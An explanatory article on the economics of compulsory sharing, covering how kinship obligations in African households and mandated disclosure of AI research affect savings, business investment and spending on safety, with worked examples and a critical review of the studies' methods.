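# How compulsory sharing rules affect private investment in research and risk reduction

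## What is a compulsory sharing rule, and how can it change investment?

A compulsory sharing rule is a law or enforced social norm that obliges a person or firm to give others part of their income, assets, research or information. A nurse who must pay her cousins' school fees out of her wage is subject to such a rule, and so is an AI company that must report its safety tests to a government office. Economists have studied these obligations among extended families in poor countries and in industries where governments made firms open their research to competitors. Much of that work is concerned that people who cannot keep what an investment yields may not invest. Investment here includes savings, businesses, research and self-protection, which is spending in advance to make a loss less likely or smaller.

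Some of these rules come from custom rather than law. *A Dark Side of Social Capital?* (di Falco and Bulte, 2011), a study of poor households in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, describes how custom lets members of an extended family claim help from one another. The anthropologist Meyer Fortes called this arrangement "sharing without reckoning". Di Falco and Bulte liken the obligation to a "family tax". Other economists speak of a kinship tax, the share of a gain that a person expects to hand over to relatives.

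A legal rule can require sharing research instead of money, and sharing it with the whole public. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose such a rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Any laboratory that releases such a model would have to publish, within one to three months, a small "analog" of it with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They estimate the direct cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of a frontier training budget. This covers computing time and hosting, but not any losses from what competitors might learn from the analog. Those losses, rather than the direct cost, could change a laboratory's research plans.

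Other rules require a firm to share information with a regulator or with its rivals. Giving a test report to a regulator that keeps it confidential does not reduce the firm's lead over its competitors, though it may cause the firm other problems. Once the report is public, competitors can read it too.

Under voluntary exchange, by contrast, either side can refuse. Di Falco and Bulte contrast kinship networks with friendship networks, where people help those who will help them back. A member who expects to lose can leave, which limits how much insurance friends can offer each other. Firms exchange information on similar terms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, notes that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders yet collaborate on aviation safety. It suggests that AI developers may also want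 to share safety advances that give little competitive edge. A compulsory rule changes what gets shared only when the owner would rather keep the money or the finding, so those are the cases where it might affect investment.

### Private and social return

An investor weighs a project's cost against its private return, which is what the investor receives. The social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. For research, the difference is large because part of the benefit, which economists call a spillover, goes to others who don't pay for it.

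Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used three decades of data on US firms to estimate that an extra dollar of research and development (R&D) brought a private return of 14 per cent and a social return of 58 per cent. They call the calculation rough. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used a smaller sample and put the social return at "at least twice" the private one. Both estimates show a wide gap before any law forces firms to share. Patents exist partly to narrow this gap by letting inventors keep more of the benefit. A sharing duty lets more people use each result, which raises the social return on research that goes ahead, but it may also cut the private return that made the research worth doing.

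Companies often capture only a small part of the benefit from their spending on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they have less reason to reduce harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, since much of the damage falls on third parties. Paying customers may not fully reward the spending either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that first pays for safety training and then bargains over access fees with several competing firms. These firms keep some of the surplus that a safer AI model creates, so the provider may spend less than would be best for the industry or for market welfare. This shortfall results from ordinary bargaining, without any sharing rule. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and not catastrophic risks.

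### How sharing can lower investment

A sharing rule can take part of the return on an investment, and it can let people rely on the efforts of others. These two effects are easy to confuse because one rule often produces both. Alger and Weibull (2007) study two siblings who each work to make a good outcome more likely, under a norm that requires a sibling with high output to give a fixed amount to one with low output.

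Some made-up numbers show what happens. Say that a good harvest yields 100 and a bad one 20, and that the luckier sibling must hand over 30. A farmer living alone gains 80 by turning a bad harvest into a good one. Under the norm the gain is 50, whatever happens to the sibling:

- If the sibling's harvest fails, a farmer who succeeds keeps 70 after the transfer, against 20 for failing as well. The norm taxes success.
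- If the sibling's harvest succeeds, a farmer who fails receives 30 and ends with 50, against 100 for succeeding. The norm cushions failure.

Effort is as hard as before but now brings each sibling less benefit, so both work less hard. Alger and Weibull reach this result in their full model of "coerced altruism".

The cushion encourages free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for while contributing less. This can happen without any transfer of money. For example, a firm that expects its rivals to find and report security flaws has less reason to look for them. Risk compensation is a different response, in which people take more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act less dangerous, as when drivers go faster because their cars have good brakes.

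Free riding can also occur when sharing is voluntary. A companion model in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) has siblings share out of affection alone. At moderate levels of affection, the siblings work less than two selfish people would, because each relies on the other. Once affection is strong, a further increase raises effort, because each sibling wants to be able to help. A social norm that forces people to share may not create this desire to help.

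People can also keep investing but move their money into things that others cannot claim. Relatives can most easily claim liquid assets, such as cash, savings or anything else that someone can quickly spend, lend or take. Di Falco and Bulte rank a household's purchases by how easily relatives could claim them. Jewellery and watches are easy to carry off and sell, furniture and clothes less so, and a repaired roof or a new floor hardly at all. A household under pressure from kin should therefore favour home improvements, and the survey data fit that prediction. The household's total spending on durable things might not fall, but it would have less to draw on when someone falls ill, because it could not readily sell a roof or floor to pay a doctor. Similarly, a firm that must publish one kind of research can assign its staff to another, or leave its best methods unwritten.

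### How sharing can raise investment

A compulsory sharing rule reduces the reward for success, but it can also make a risky project bearable. Suppose a project costs 1 and pays either 3 or nothing, with equal odds. The average payoff of 1.5 exceeds the cost, but a family whose whole reserve is 1 may sensibly refuse to risk it. If relatives must feed the family after a failure, the family can take the risk, and may accept giving up part of the 3 in exchange. This works best when the relatives' fortunes differ, because a drought that ruins every farm in the valley leaves nobody able to help.

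In research, sharing can make each firm's own work more productive. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, consider industries in which each invention builds on the last, as the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. They also assume that firms try different lines of research, so two firms are more likely than one to reach a given goal. If each of two firms has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Imitation then reduces an inventor's profit now but raises the chance of a follow-on invention from which the inventor can profit later, so the inventor may gain overall.

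Bessen and Maskin's argument requires that inventors still earn something when imitated, because rivals need time or specialised skills to catch up. They accept that if copying were instant and free, revenue would fall to zero and some protection would be essential. They also do not study compulsory sharing. The firms in their model lack patent protection, but they do not have to explain their methods to competitors. A firm's ability to use shared findings also depends on its absorptive capacity, the skill in using others' findings that it builds by doing its own research. A firm that stops doing research and relies on its rivals' results may eventually be unable to use them.

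Finally, a compulsory contribution can pay for something that no member would fund alone. Suppose a testing facility costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of five firms. No single firm will build it, although together they value it at 15. A levy of 2 on each firm covers the cost and leaves each better off by 1. A voluntary fund might fail, since each firm would rather use the facility for free while the other four pay 2.50 each. Safety research may also cost more than it is worth to any one firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and large upfront costs probably leave exploratory AI safety research undersupplied, and that an insurance mandate could concentrate the work, potentially in a single entity. This argument rests on the general economics of research, and the paper does not measure how much safety research is missing.

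### Sharing a rival good

How these forces balance depends on what the rule covers. Money is a rival good: what one person uses, another cannot. So is compute, the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Knowledge is non-rival, because a firm that passes on a finding still has it. Three things that AI developers might have to share are knowledge of this kind:

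- Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm.
- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- Capability findings are research results that make models more powerful.

Start with money. One member of a group of five can invest 1 and get back 1.5. A rule takes a share *t* of the return and splits it equally among all five members, the investor included. The investor keeps

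1.5(1 − *t*) + 1.5*t*/5 = 1.5 − 1.2*t*.

When *t* is 0.3, the investor keeps 1.14, which is more than the outlay of 1, and so invests. When *t* is 0.5, the investor would keep only 0.90 and does not invest. The investor stops investing once *t* rises above about 0.42, even though the project is unchanged and would still give the group a net gain of 0.5.

Payments from the other members' investments don't give a member a reason to invest, because the member receives them either way. At *t* = 0.5, each of the other four contributes 0.15 when they invest, or 0.60 in all. If all five invest, each has a net gain of 0.50, but a member who doesn't invest while the other four do gains 0.60. Every member faces the same comparison, so no one invests, even though all five would prefer that everyone did.

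The investor also gets back a smaller part of the pool in a larger group. When 40 per cent is shared, the investor ends up with 1.02 in a group of five but only 0.93 in a group of twenty.

The result also depends on the rule taking a share of the gross return. If the group first let the investor recover the outlay and then shared half of the 0.5 profit among its members, the investor would keep 0.30, and investing would still be profitable. But someone would have to verify the outlay, which is hard when much of it is the investor's own effort.

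### Sharing knowledge

Suppose a research project costs a firm 1. The results are worth 0.8 to the firm in its own operations, and another 0.5 because rivals lack them. Without a sharing rule, the firm receives 1.3 and goes ahead. If a rule gives the results to every rival, the firm receives only 0.8, which is less than the project's cost, so it drops the project.

If the results had been worth 1.2 in the firm's own use, the firm would still have done the research under the same rule. Its profit would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, and its rivals would have had the results too. Once the firm has lost its advantage, the number of recipients makes no further difference, because twenty firms can use a finding as easily as five, whereas a sum of money would have to be divided among them.

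The effect of a sharing rule on investment in a piece of research therefore depends on how much of the research's value to the firm remains once competitors have it. This can be hard for outsiders to judge. A method that prevents accidents in a firm's own product may keep most of its value, unless customers were choosing the firm because its product was safer. For simplicity, the example leaves out the help a firm gets from its rivals' disclosures and the temptation to wait for them.

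### When less private investment is no loss

A sharing rule can reduce private investment without doing harm, because some of the lost work may have been duplication. Bessen and Maskin's account of a patent race shows how such duplication arises. Suppose an invention is worth 10 and research costs each firm 1. One firm alone has a 30 per cent chance of success. A second firm taking nearly the same approach would raise the overall chance only to 35 per cent, so its research would add 0.5 in expected value, half its cost. But the second firm would have an even chance of getting any patent, so its own expected return would be 1.75 (half of 35 per cent of 10), and it would join the race despite the net loss to society. A sharing rule that made the patent less valuable might keep the second firm out without a loss to society, provided that it did not also drive away the first.

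Other investment is profitable because it takes business from rivals. In the research example above, suppose the advantage of 0.5 comes entirely from rivals' lost sales, with no gain to customers. If the firm keeps the results to itself, the project costs 1 and is worth only 0.8 to society, though the firm still makes a profit. Lucking and colleagues point out that if this business stealing outweighed the spread of knowledge, firms would do too much research, in a kind of "arms race". They separated the two effects by comparing firms that patent in similar technologies with firms that sell in the same markets, and found that the knowledge spillovers were larger. On average, then, US firms do too little research, and a rule that discouraged it generally would be harmful. Firms in particular races may still invest too much. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025)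 warns of such a race among AI developers, in which competition pushes model development ahead of safeguards. Less spending on speed would not obviously be a loss there.

In Tsoy's model, competition generally drives the firms that buy access to the AI model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. That extra investment might seem wasteful if one counts only the industry's losses, but not if one counts its customers' losses too.

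In Alger and Weibull's model, two siblings who share through a fixed transfer work less than they would alone, but are better off in expectation. Each gives up some output on average in return for insurance against the worst year. The result may not extend to larger families, where a successful worker with thirty claimants may not find the exchange worthwhile.

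## Do people who must share with relatives save less?

Di Falco and Bulte found that households in KwaZulu-Natal with more close relatives saved a smaller share of their money, but their surveys cannot show that the relatives were the cause. Two later experiments, in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, provide better evidence of cause because researchers changed how much relatives could find out about a person's money. Some people gave up income to keep their money hidden, and others worked more once they could hide their earnings.

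### The KwaZulu-Natal surveys

Di Falco and Bulte studied the poor black households from a 1993 survey of living standards across South Africa. Researchers traced the households again in 1998 and 2004. These families had little to save. On average, they put 3.2 per cent of their budget into bank accounts or a stokvel, a local credit cooperative.

In each round, interviewers asked households to list everyone who had lived in the house for at least 15 days in the past year. Di Falco and Bulte counted the relatives on this list who were not currently living there, defined as having spent at most 15 of the last 30 days in the house. The average household had 1.7 such relatives, and the largest count was 20. The count leaves out relatives who never came to stay. It also measures only how many people might press the household for help, because the surveys had too little information on what households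 gave away.

Di Falco and Bulte then related the number of relatives to the household's budget, using an equation of this form:

share of budget = *a* + *b* × log of total spending + *c* × number of relatives + other household characteristics.

They estimated it separately for savings and for four kinds of goods, including jewellery and home improvements. The number *c* is the change in the budget share associated with one more relative. The other characteristics include household size, the average age of members, whether the household is rural and how close it is to a road.

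Comparing different households could mislead. Relatives may live together because they are poor, and poor households save little whatever their kin ask of them. One remedy is a fixed-effects estimate, which compares each household with itself in different years and so removes the influence of any household trait that stays the same.

Di Falco and Bulte also used an instrument, a variable that predicts how many relatives a household has but should not otherwise affect its spending. They chose the average number of relatives among households in the same neighbourhood. They predicted each household's number of relatives partly from this average, then compared the prediction with what the household bought and saved.

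| Use of money | Average share of budget | Change per extra relative, fixed effects only | Change per extra relative, with instruments | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home improvements | 7.7% | −0.2 points | +3.5 points | +0.85 |
| Furniture | 9.2% | −0.5 points | −4.2 points | −0.78 |
| Clothes | 13.1% | −1.4 points | −17.7 points | −2.3 |
| Jewellery and watches | 1.8% | 0.0 points | −1.4 points | −1.33 |
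| Savings | 3.2% | −0.2 points | −2.3 points | −1.24 |

The elasticities in the last column come from the estimates that use instruments. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. An elasticity of −1.24 means that a household with 10 per cent more relatives than average saved about 12 per cent less.

The average household saved 32 of every 1,000 rand. The estimate implies that it would save about 9 if it had one more relative.

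Households with more relatives spent more on roofs and floors and less on everything that a relative could take, as they would under a kinship tax. The sizes of these differences fit that explanation less well. Di Falco and Bulte expected a weaker response for clothes than for jewellery, because jewellery is easier to sell, but the response for clothes was much stronger.

### Weak points in the estimates

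Most of the effect disappears without the instruments. The fixed-effects estimate implies that a household with one more relative would save 30 rand out of every 1,000 instead of 32. That is an elasticity of about −0.12, a tenth of the published figure. Spending on jewellery does not change. Spending on home improvements falls slightly instead of rising, though by too little to distinguish from chance. So the evidence that households moved money into home improvements depends entirely on the instruments.

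Di Falco and Bulte have a reason to prefer the larger figures. A household's number of relatives may change little between surveys, and the counts are imprecise. If most of the recorded change is counting error, a fixed-effects estimate can be near zero even when the true effect is large.

But the instrument has problems too, because it works only if the neighbourhood average has no other connection with how people spend and save. Neighbourhoods differ in wealth, jobs and AIDS deaths, and any of these could affect both how often relatives come to stay and how much a household saves. Di Falco and Bulte got similar results when they allowed for unmeasured differences among the 63 neighbourhoods, but their method generally relies on the assumption in doubt, that these differences are unrelated to the instrument.

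The neighbourhood average is also a fairly weak predictor of a household's own relatives, and weak instruments can give erratic results. The F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is between 7 and 9.2 for the number of relatives, and researchers generally want at least 10. The estimate for clothes looks erratic, because it implies that one more relative would cut the clothing share by 17.7 percentage points, when the average household spent only 13.1 per cent of its budget on clothes.

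The jewellery elasticity of −1.33 deserves little weight because at least one of the instruments behind it is probably invalid. Di Falco and Bulte also used income as a stand-in for total spending, which gave them more instruments than the method needs. They could therefore run an overidentification test, which checks whether the instruments agree with one another. For jewellery, the reported p-value, the probability of so much disagreement if all the instruments were valid, is zero. For savings it is 0.25, which passes the test, although instruments can also agree because they all bias the estimate in the same direction.

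The furniture figure has a smaller flaw. Di Falco and Bulte report that they calculated the elasticities from a version of the model that allows for outside influences on household size, but the −0.78 matches a different version. In the version they name, the furniture estimate is larger but not statistically significant.

The savings result is the most robust of the five. Di Falco and Bulte estimated the relationship between the number of close relatives and savings in six ways, with and without instruments, and it was negative and statistically significant each time. Households with more close relatives probably saved less, but the difference could be anywhere from slight to very large.

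### A tax or an insurance policy?

A household with many relatives might save less because of a kinship tax, but also because relatives may help in an emergency, which reduces the reserve it needs. Di Falco and Bulte call this help kin insurance. A household that saves little because its kin insure it well may be no worse off.

They argue that spending on furniture and clothes supports the kinship tax explanation over the insurance one. If kin insurance freed households from the need to save, they should spend some of the extra money on furniture and clothes, whereas households trying to avoid a kinship tax should buy less of both. Households with more relatives did buy less of both, and the result holds even without the instrumental variables.

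The argument is reasonable, but a simpler explanation may be that households with more relatives spent more on feeding guests, which left less for clothes or savings. The relatives counted were people who had recently stayed in the house. Di Falco and Bulte found some evidence that food consumption per head rose with the number of relatives. They interpret this as another way of avoiding the tax, since nobody can claim food that is already eaten. It could equally be the cost of feeding visitors whom the surveys did not count as residents. Relatives may also lend one another furniture or hand down clothes, which would reduce what each household needs to buy.

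Savings should fall under either explanation, so the fall in savings isn't evidence for one over the other. The furniture and clothing results make it less likely that insurance alone explains the fall, but they don't show how much of it came from pressure to share.

Households with more relatives also had fewer resources overall. Each extra relative was associated with 259 rand less among the poorest 30 per cent of households, and with 2,220 rand less among those between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Di Falco and Bulte call this evidence tentative. The larger difference among richer households may not be a larger share of their resources, and poverty may itself have led relatives to live together.

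### Borrowing in order to look poor

Di Falco and Bulte drew some of their inspiration from a colleague whose car seemed too expensive for his salary. They learned that he owned it to convince his relatives that he had little or nothing left to give them.

Some savers in Cameroon take out loans to avoid sharing with relatives. *Pretending to Be Poor* (Baland, Guirkinger and Mali, 2011) studied credit cooperatives where members can both save and borrow. In 19 per cent of the loans, the borrower had enough savings in the same cooperative to cover the whole amount, but still paid net interest of about 24 per cent a year to borrow.

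In interviews, members said that taking a loan makes friends and relatives think the borrower has no savings, which helps the borrower avoid requests for money. This can work only if relatives hear about the loan and not about the savings. Many borrowers must also really be short of money, or relatives would not believe that a loan is a sign of poverty.

A member who borrows 100,000 francs while holding the same amount in savings pays about 24,000 francs a year to appear poor. That would be worthwhile if relatives would otherwise claim more. Some members may have borrowed for other reasons. *Pretending to Be Poor* describes a rule that limited each loan to between three and five times the member's savings, so someone who hoped to take a larger loan later had a reason to leave the savings alone. A loan also forces the borrower to put money aside for repayments, which may suit people who find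 it hard to save.

Baland and colleagues became more cautious about alternative explanations for the borrowing. In the abstract of an earlier version, which the economist Bellemare has reproduced, they ruled out a wish for a good credit rating and problems of self-control. In the published abstract, they accept that traditional explanations may account for part of the borrowing.

People elsewhere also pay to put their savings out of reach, and not always because of relatives. Somville's *Daily Collectors, Public Good Provision and Private Consumption* describes very poor savers in urban Benin who hand small sums to a collector and get them back after a month, minus a fee that amounts to a return of −3.3 per cent. Economists have mostly explained this by the danger of keeping cash at home and people's wish to commit themselves to saving. High costs alone are therefore weak evidence of family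 pressure. The Cameroonian loans show that many people borrowed when they didn't need to, but the evidence for their motive is what members told interviewers.

### Hiding income in Kenyan villages

Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, tested the motive by randomly choosing whose income the neighbours would hear about. They ran their experiment in 2009 in 26 farming communities in western Kenya, with an average of 83 people at each session. Requests for money were common there. In the three months before the survey, 42 per cent of the participants' households had been asked for a gift or loan.

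Each participant received either 80 or 180 Kenyan shillings, worth about $1.05 or $2.35, and divided the coins between a savings cup and a business cup. The savings were safe but earned nothing. The participant then tossed a coin to decide whether the business money came back fivefold or was lost, so each shilling in the business cup returned 2.50 on average. Everyone knew that half the participants had received 180 shillings, but not which ones.

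Jakiela and Ozier also assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

- In the private condition, nobody else learned what the participant had done.
- In the public condition, participants had to announce to the whole session how much they had put in the business cup and whether they had won.
- In the price condition, participants had to make the same announcement unless they paid a fee, set at random between 10 and 60 shillings.

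The amount in the savings cup always stayed secret, so someone with 180 shillings could pass for someone with 80 by putting no more than 80 in the business cup, keeping at least 100 shillings hidden. Hiding money this way reduced expected earnings, since a woman with 180 shillings would end with 300 on average if she invested 80, compared with 360 if she invested 120.

Many women accepted this cost. Among those with 180 shillings, women who faced an announcement were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less than women in the private condition, an increase of roughly a quarter. They were also 6 to 7 points more likely to invest exactly 80, the most they could invest while keeping the secret. Announcements were assigned at random, so visibility caused these differences.

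Men with 180 shillings invested much the same amounts in public as in private, but this does not establish that only women feel the pressure. Jakiela and Ozier tested the difference between the sexes directly and found it only marginally significant for investing 80 shillings or less, and not significant for investing exactly 80. Men may also have had less use for this way of hiding money, or may not have noticed it.

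The effect was largest among women with close relatives in the room, who were 42 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less when they faced an announcement. For women without relatives there, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant. Having relatives elsewhere in the village did not explain the difference, and women did not hide more when their husbands were present.

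However, Jakiela and Ozier did not randomly assign whose relatives attended, so women with relatives in the room may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The comparison suggests that kin matter more than neighbours, but does not prove it.

In the price condition, 627 people had enough money left to pay the fee, and 30 per cent of them paid it. Those who paid gave up an average of 15 per cent of their earnings from the experiment. Men and women were similarly willing to pay. Stage fright probably doesn't explain the payments, because participants could ask a member of the research team to make the announcement for them. People with little left to hide also paid less often than they would have if they had simply disliked attention.

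Jakiela and Ozier used all of these choices to estimate the kinship tax that people seemed to expect. For women it was about 4 per cent of visible income, or 8 per cent for those with close relatives present. For men it was between 2 and 3 per cent and only marginally significant. Some people paid 15 per cent to stay silent, which makes sense only if they expected to lose more than that. The estimated rates are lower because most people refused to pay, so the model treats many of the payments as the result of personal quirks or mistakes. It estimates the rate from how choices changed with the fee and the amount at stake.

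Even a small kinship tax can matter for a barely profitable investment. Jakiela and Ozier simulated women deciding whether to start a small business at various rates of return. On average, 60 per cent would start one without the tax, but only 44 per cent would with a tax of 8 per cent. When the business was very profitable, the tax made almost no difference. The simulation applies the tax to all revenue, not just profit, which makes the effect larger.

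The experiment also shows why pressure to share may not reduce saving. The women who hid their income put more into the savings cup, because nobody could see it, and less into a visible investment with a better return. Di Falco and Bulte, however, assumed that relatives in KwaZulu-Natal know about each other's assets and can easily claim money in the bank. Where relatives can't see a savings account, a kinship tax could lead people to save more and invest less.

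The money in the experiment was a windfall, and people might protect their wages from relatives differently. Outside the experiment, Jakiela and Ozier found that in villages where women hid more, households had fewer possessions, wages were lower and fewer people used fertiliser. This is only a correlation across 26 villages, and they warn against interpreting it as causal. Pressure to share may keep a village poor, but poor villages may also rely more on sharing to survive.

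### Working more when earnings are private

*The Social Tax* (Carranza, Donald and colleagues, 2025), a more recent field experiment, studied money that people had earned. The participants worked in cashew-processing plants in Côte d'Ivoire and earned a set rate for each unit they produced. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, the sample was 474 workers, nearly all of them women. They gave 25 to 35 per cent of their earnings to people outside their households, mostly extended family. This is much more than the kinship tax estimated in Kenya, though the workers may have given some of the money gladly.

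Carranza and colleagues offered some of the workers a private savings account, which was blocked so that nobody could press them to withdraw the money. Over nine months, workers could deposit only what they earned above their previous level. For example, a worker whose earnings rose from 10,000 to 11,000 francs could deposit 1,000.

The account protected only the reward for extra work, which made the results easier to interpret. If it had protected a worker's whole wage, she would have kept more money without working harder, and might have decided to work less.

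Workers who received the offer came to work 6.5 per cent more often and earned 9.4 per cent more. The effect was concentrated among those who had reported more pressure to share before the experiment. An earlier version of the study, by Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2022), reported increases of 10 per cent in attendance and 11 per cent in earnings.

A blocked account can also help people who struggle with self-control. To separate this effect from family pressure, Carranza and colleagues ran a supplementary experiment in which all the accounts were blocked but only some were private. When the worker's relatives and friends knew about the account, 14 per cent of workers accepted it. When it was private, 60 per cent did, and earnings were 8.8 per cent higher. Self-control can't easily explain this gap, because both accounts locked the money away equally well. Carranza and colleagues call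 their evidence on the mechanism suggestive.

The researchers also compared social groups in several countries, including the United States, and found that groups whose members give each other more money work fewer hours. This correlation doesn't show that sharing reduces work, since people who can't find enough work may depend more on gifts. The account experiment provides much stronger evidence, though it concerns work effort, not total household savings.

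Workers with private accounts did not give less money to other people, so their extra earnings came at no visible cost to their families, at least over nine months. The accounts were voluntary and covered only additional income, and relatives could still ask for help from the rest of the workers' income. Di Falco and Bulte suggest that better access to banks could weaken the harmful effects of kin obligations, since in their study of soil and water conservation in Ethiopia those effects appeared only where farmers lacked formal financial services.

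## Does sharing with relatives reduce investment in businesses and in protection against shocks?

In several African countries, farmers and small firms under more pressure to share with relatives appear to invest less. Much of this evidence comes from comparing families that may also differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In rural Mexico, by contrast, only families with relatives nearby used extra money to keep more of their children in school.

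### Protection against bad weather

Di Falco and Bulte (2013), in *The Impact of Kinship Networks on the Adoption of Risk-Mitigating Strategies*, studied farmers in rural Ethiopia who could protect their land by planting trees or conserving soil and water. These measures reduce the damage from bad weather, but many farmers don't use them. Di Falco and Bulte found evidence that compulsory sharing among kin encourages free riding and weakens farmers' incentive to protect themselves.

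Suppose that drought comes one year in four and costs a farmer 80, or only 40 if the farm has terraces. The terraces cost 6 a year and save 10 a year on average, so a farmer who bears the whole loss builds them. If relatives always cover half of any loss, the terraces save the farmer only 5 a year, which is less than they cost. The farmer then doesn't build them, although the family as a whole would gain 4 a year.

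A kinship tax could have the same effect, because a farmer with terraces harvests more in a drought than relatives without them, who may then ask for a share. If farmers with many relatives build fewer terraces, that alone doesn't show which of the two is the cause. Researchers would also need to know who paid whom after a drought.

There are reasons to doubt both explanations. A farmer would be unwise to count on relatives nearby, because their crops may fail in the same drought. And farmers who wanted to keep their wealth from relatives would have reason to build more terraces, since relatives can't take terraces away, though they can still claim part of the crop.

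Di Falco and Bulte fairly call their evidence suggestive. Farmers with large families may have poorer land, or more people to dig terraces. As in their KwaZulu-Natal study, they used instrumental variables to remove the effects of such differences, which works only if the instrument is valid.

They also found signs that credit can substitute for social networks. A farmer who can borrow after a failed harvest needs relatives less, and so has less reason to rely on them beforehand. But farmers with access to credit may also be richer or live closer to a town, and either could itself affect how they look after their land.

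### Investing when others can ask for a share

A laboratory experiment can vary the pressure to share while keeping everything else the same. In *Altruism and the pressure to share*, Di Falco, Lokina and colleagues (2019) recruited 240 undergraduates at an agricultural university in Morogoro, Tanzania, and divided them into groups of three senders and three receivers.

Each sender started with 5,000 shillings, somewhat less than a day's wage in the region, and could invest any part of it. A coin toss determined whether the investment tripled or was lost, so every 1,000 shillings invested returned 1,500 on average. Senders then chose how much to give each receiver. The instructions described one receiver as a close relative, one as a member of the extended family and one as a neighbour, but the students were anonymous and these ties were fictional.

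In some conditions, receivers could ask for money, and nearly all of them did. Senders were free to refuse. In some conditions, senders could also pay between 200 and 500 shillings per receiver to hide a successful investment. The amounts they gave varied widely:

| Could receivers ask? | Could senders hide a gain? | Average amount given | Share of sender's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,093 shillings | 15% |
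| Yes | No | 1,806 shillings | 26% |
| No | Yes | 418 shillings | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | 588 shillings | 8% |

Senders invested the most when they could hide a gain and receivers could not ask for money. They invested less in both conditions where receivers could ask. The clearest comparison is between the two conditions that allowed hiding, because they differed only in whether receivers could ask.

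Why requests had this effect is less clear. When receivers knew a sender's income and could ask for money, senders gave about 25 shillings more for every extra 100 they had. This works like a 25% tax that shares losses as well as gains. A sender who invests 1,000 shillings and wins gains 2,000 and keeps 1,500 of it. A sender who loses the 1,000 gives away 250 less, so the net loss is 750. The average gain falls from 500 to 375, but the gamble is still profitable and is less risky. A sender who cared only about money would have had little reason to invest less. Perhaps some students disliked the idea of refusing requests after a win.

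All 30 senders paid to hide money when nobody could ask them for anything, but only 14 of 30 did when receivers could ask. If people hide money mainly to avoid requests, more senders should have paid when receivers could ask.

The effect might be stronger in real families than in this experiment, because relatives can punish someone who refuses to share and these receivers could not. It might also be weaker, because relatives can return the favour in a bad year, whereas the students played only once.

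### Less money to invest

Relatives who take part of an owner's income may also help when the owner falls ill. Grimm, Hartwig and Lay (2013), in *Does Forced Solidarity Hamper Investment in Small and Micro Enterprises?*, model this exchange for a tailor who works in the city and has family in a village. The tailor can choose between two courses:

- A tailor who stays in the kinship network sends relatives a share *t* of this year's income. In return, they cover the whole cost of any disaster, such as a serious illness.
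- A tailor who leaves the network pays nothing and has no insurance. Relatives punish the refusal, for example by harassing the tailor or excluding him from ceremonies.

Tailors in the model cannot borrow, so they have to pay for new equipment out of this year's income. A tailor who stays in the network invests an amount *I* that satisfies

*f*′(*K* + *I*) = (1/*β*) × [*f*(*K* + *I*) / ((1 − *t*)*Y* − *I*)]^*θ*.

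Here *Y* is this year's income, *K* is the equipment the tailor already has, and *f* gives next year's income from a given amount of equipment. The left-hand side, *f*′, is the extra income from a little more equipment. The tailor's patience is *β* and aversion to risk is *θ*. A higher *t* leaves the tailor less to live on this year, which raises the right-hand side. An investment must then bring a higher return to be worthwhile, so the tailor invests less.

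For example, a tailor who earns 100 might invest 30 and live on 70. If relatives first take 30, the tailor might invest 20 and live on 50.

In this model, relatives take a share of this year's income but none of what the new equipment earns next year, so they do not reduce the reward for investing. The tailor invests less only because he lacks cash. If he could borrow 10 on good terms, he might still invest 30. The assumption that tailors can't borrow is realistic for this group, since only 2.6 per cent of those interviewed in 2012 had used a bank or microfinance loan.

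Cautious tailors and those with little equipment are more likely to stay in the network. Having more relatives could make a tailor more or less likely to stay, because more relatives take more of the tailor's income but also punish a refusal more severely.

Grimm and colleagues tested the model on 278 tailors who had moved to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from elsewhere in the country. In a year, they sent an average of 238 euros to others, mainly relatives, and invested 223 euros. About 27 per cent agreed that it could be better not to develop a business because of requests from family or friends.

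The amount a tailor sends home is a poor measure of family pressure, because tailors who resist the pressure send less. Grimm and colleagues therefore used the number of living siblings, which averaged 4.8. Each additional sibling was associated with about 9 per cent less investment, or roughly 20 euros a year for the average tailor. This estimate controls for household possessions, the parents' schooling and the father's occupation, among other things.

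The more cautious tailors invested less and sent more money home, as the model predicts. Mossi tailors, whose ethnic group has strong norms of sharing, invested about half as much as other tailors.

### Did some tailors really leave the network?

To test whether tailors follow two separate courses, Grimm and colleagues put the 151 tailors who had invested more money than they sent home in a "growth" group and the other 127 in an "insurance" group. Having siblings was associated with lower investment in the insurance group but not in the growth group. Grimm and colleagues conclude that tailors in the growth group had left their sharing networks.

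This conclusion is weaker than the overall result for siblings. The grouping depends on how much people invested, so any tailor who sent money home and invested nothing went into the insurance group. Nearly all tailors sent some money, so most of those in the growth group were still supporting somebody.

The result also depends on the few tailors who had no living siblings, about 11 people or 4 per cent of the whole sample. In the insurance group, tailors with one to three siblings invested far less than those with none, but having more than three made little further difference.

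The relatives also provided far less than the full insurance assumed in the model. Nearly 80 per cent of the tailors reported a shock in the past year, such as a medical bill, a death in the household or a customer who did not pay, but only 21 per cent reported help from relatives or friends. But tailors who supported more people were more likely to receive help, so the payments did buy some protection.

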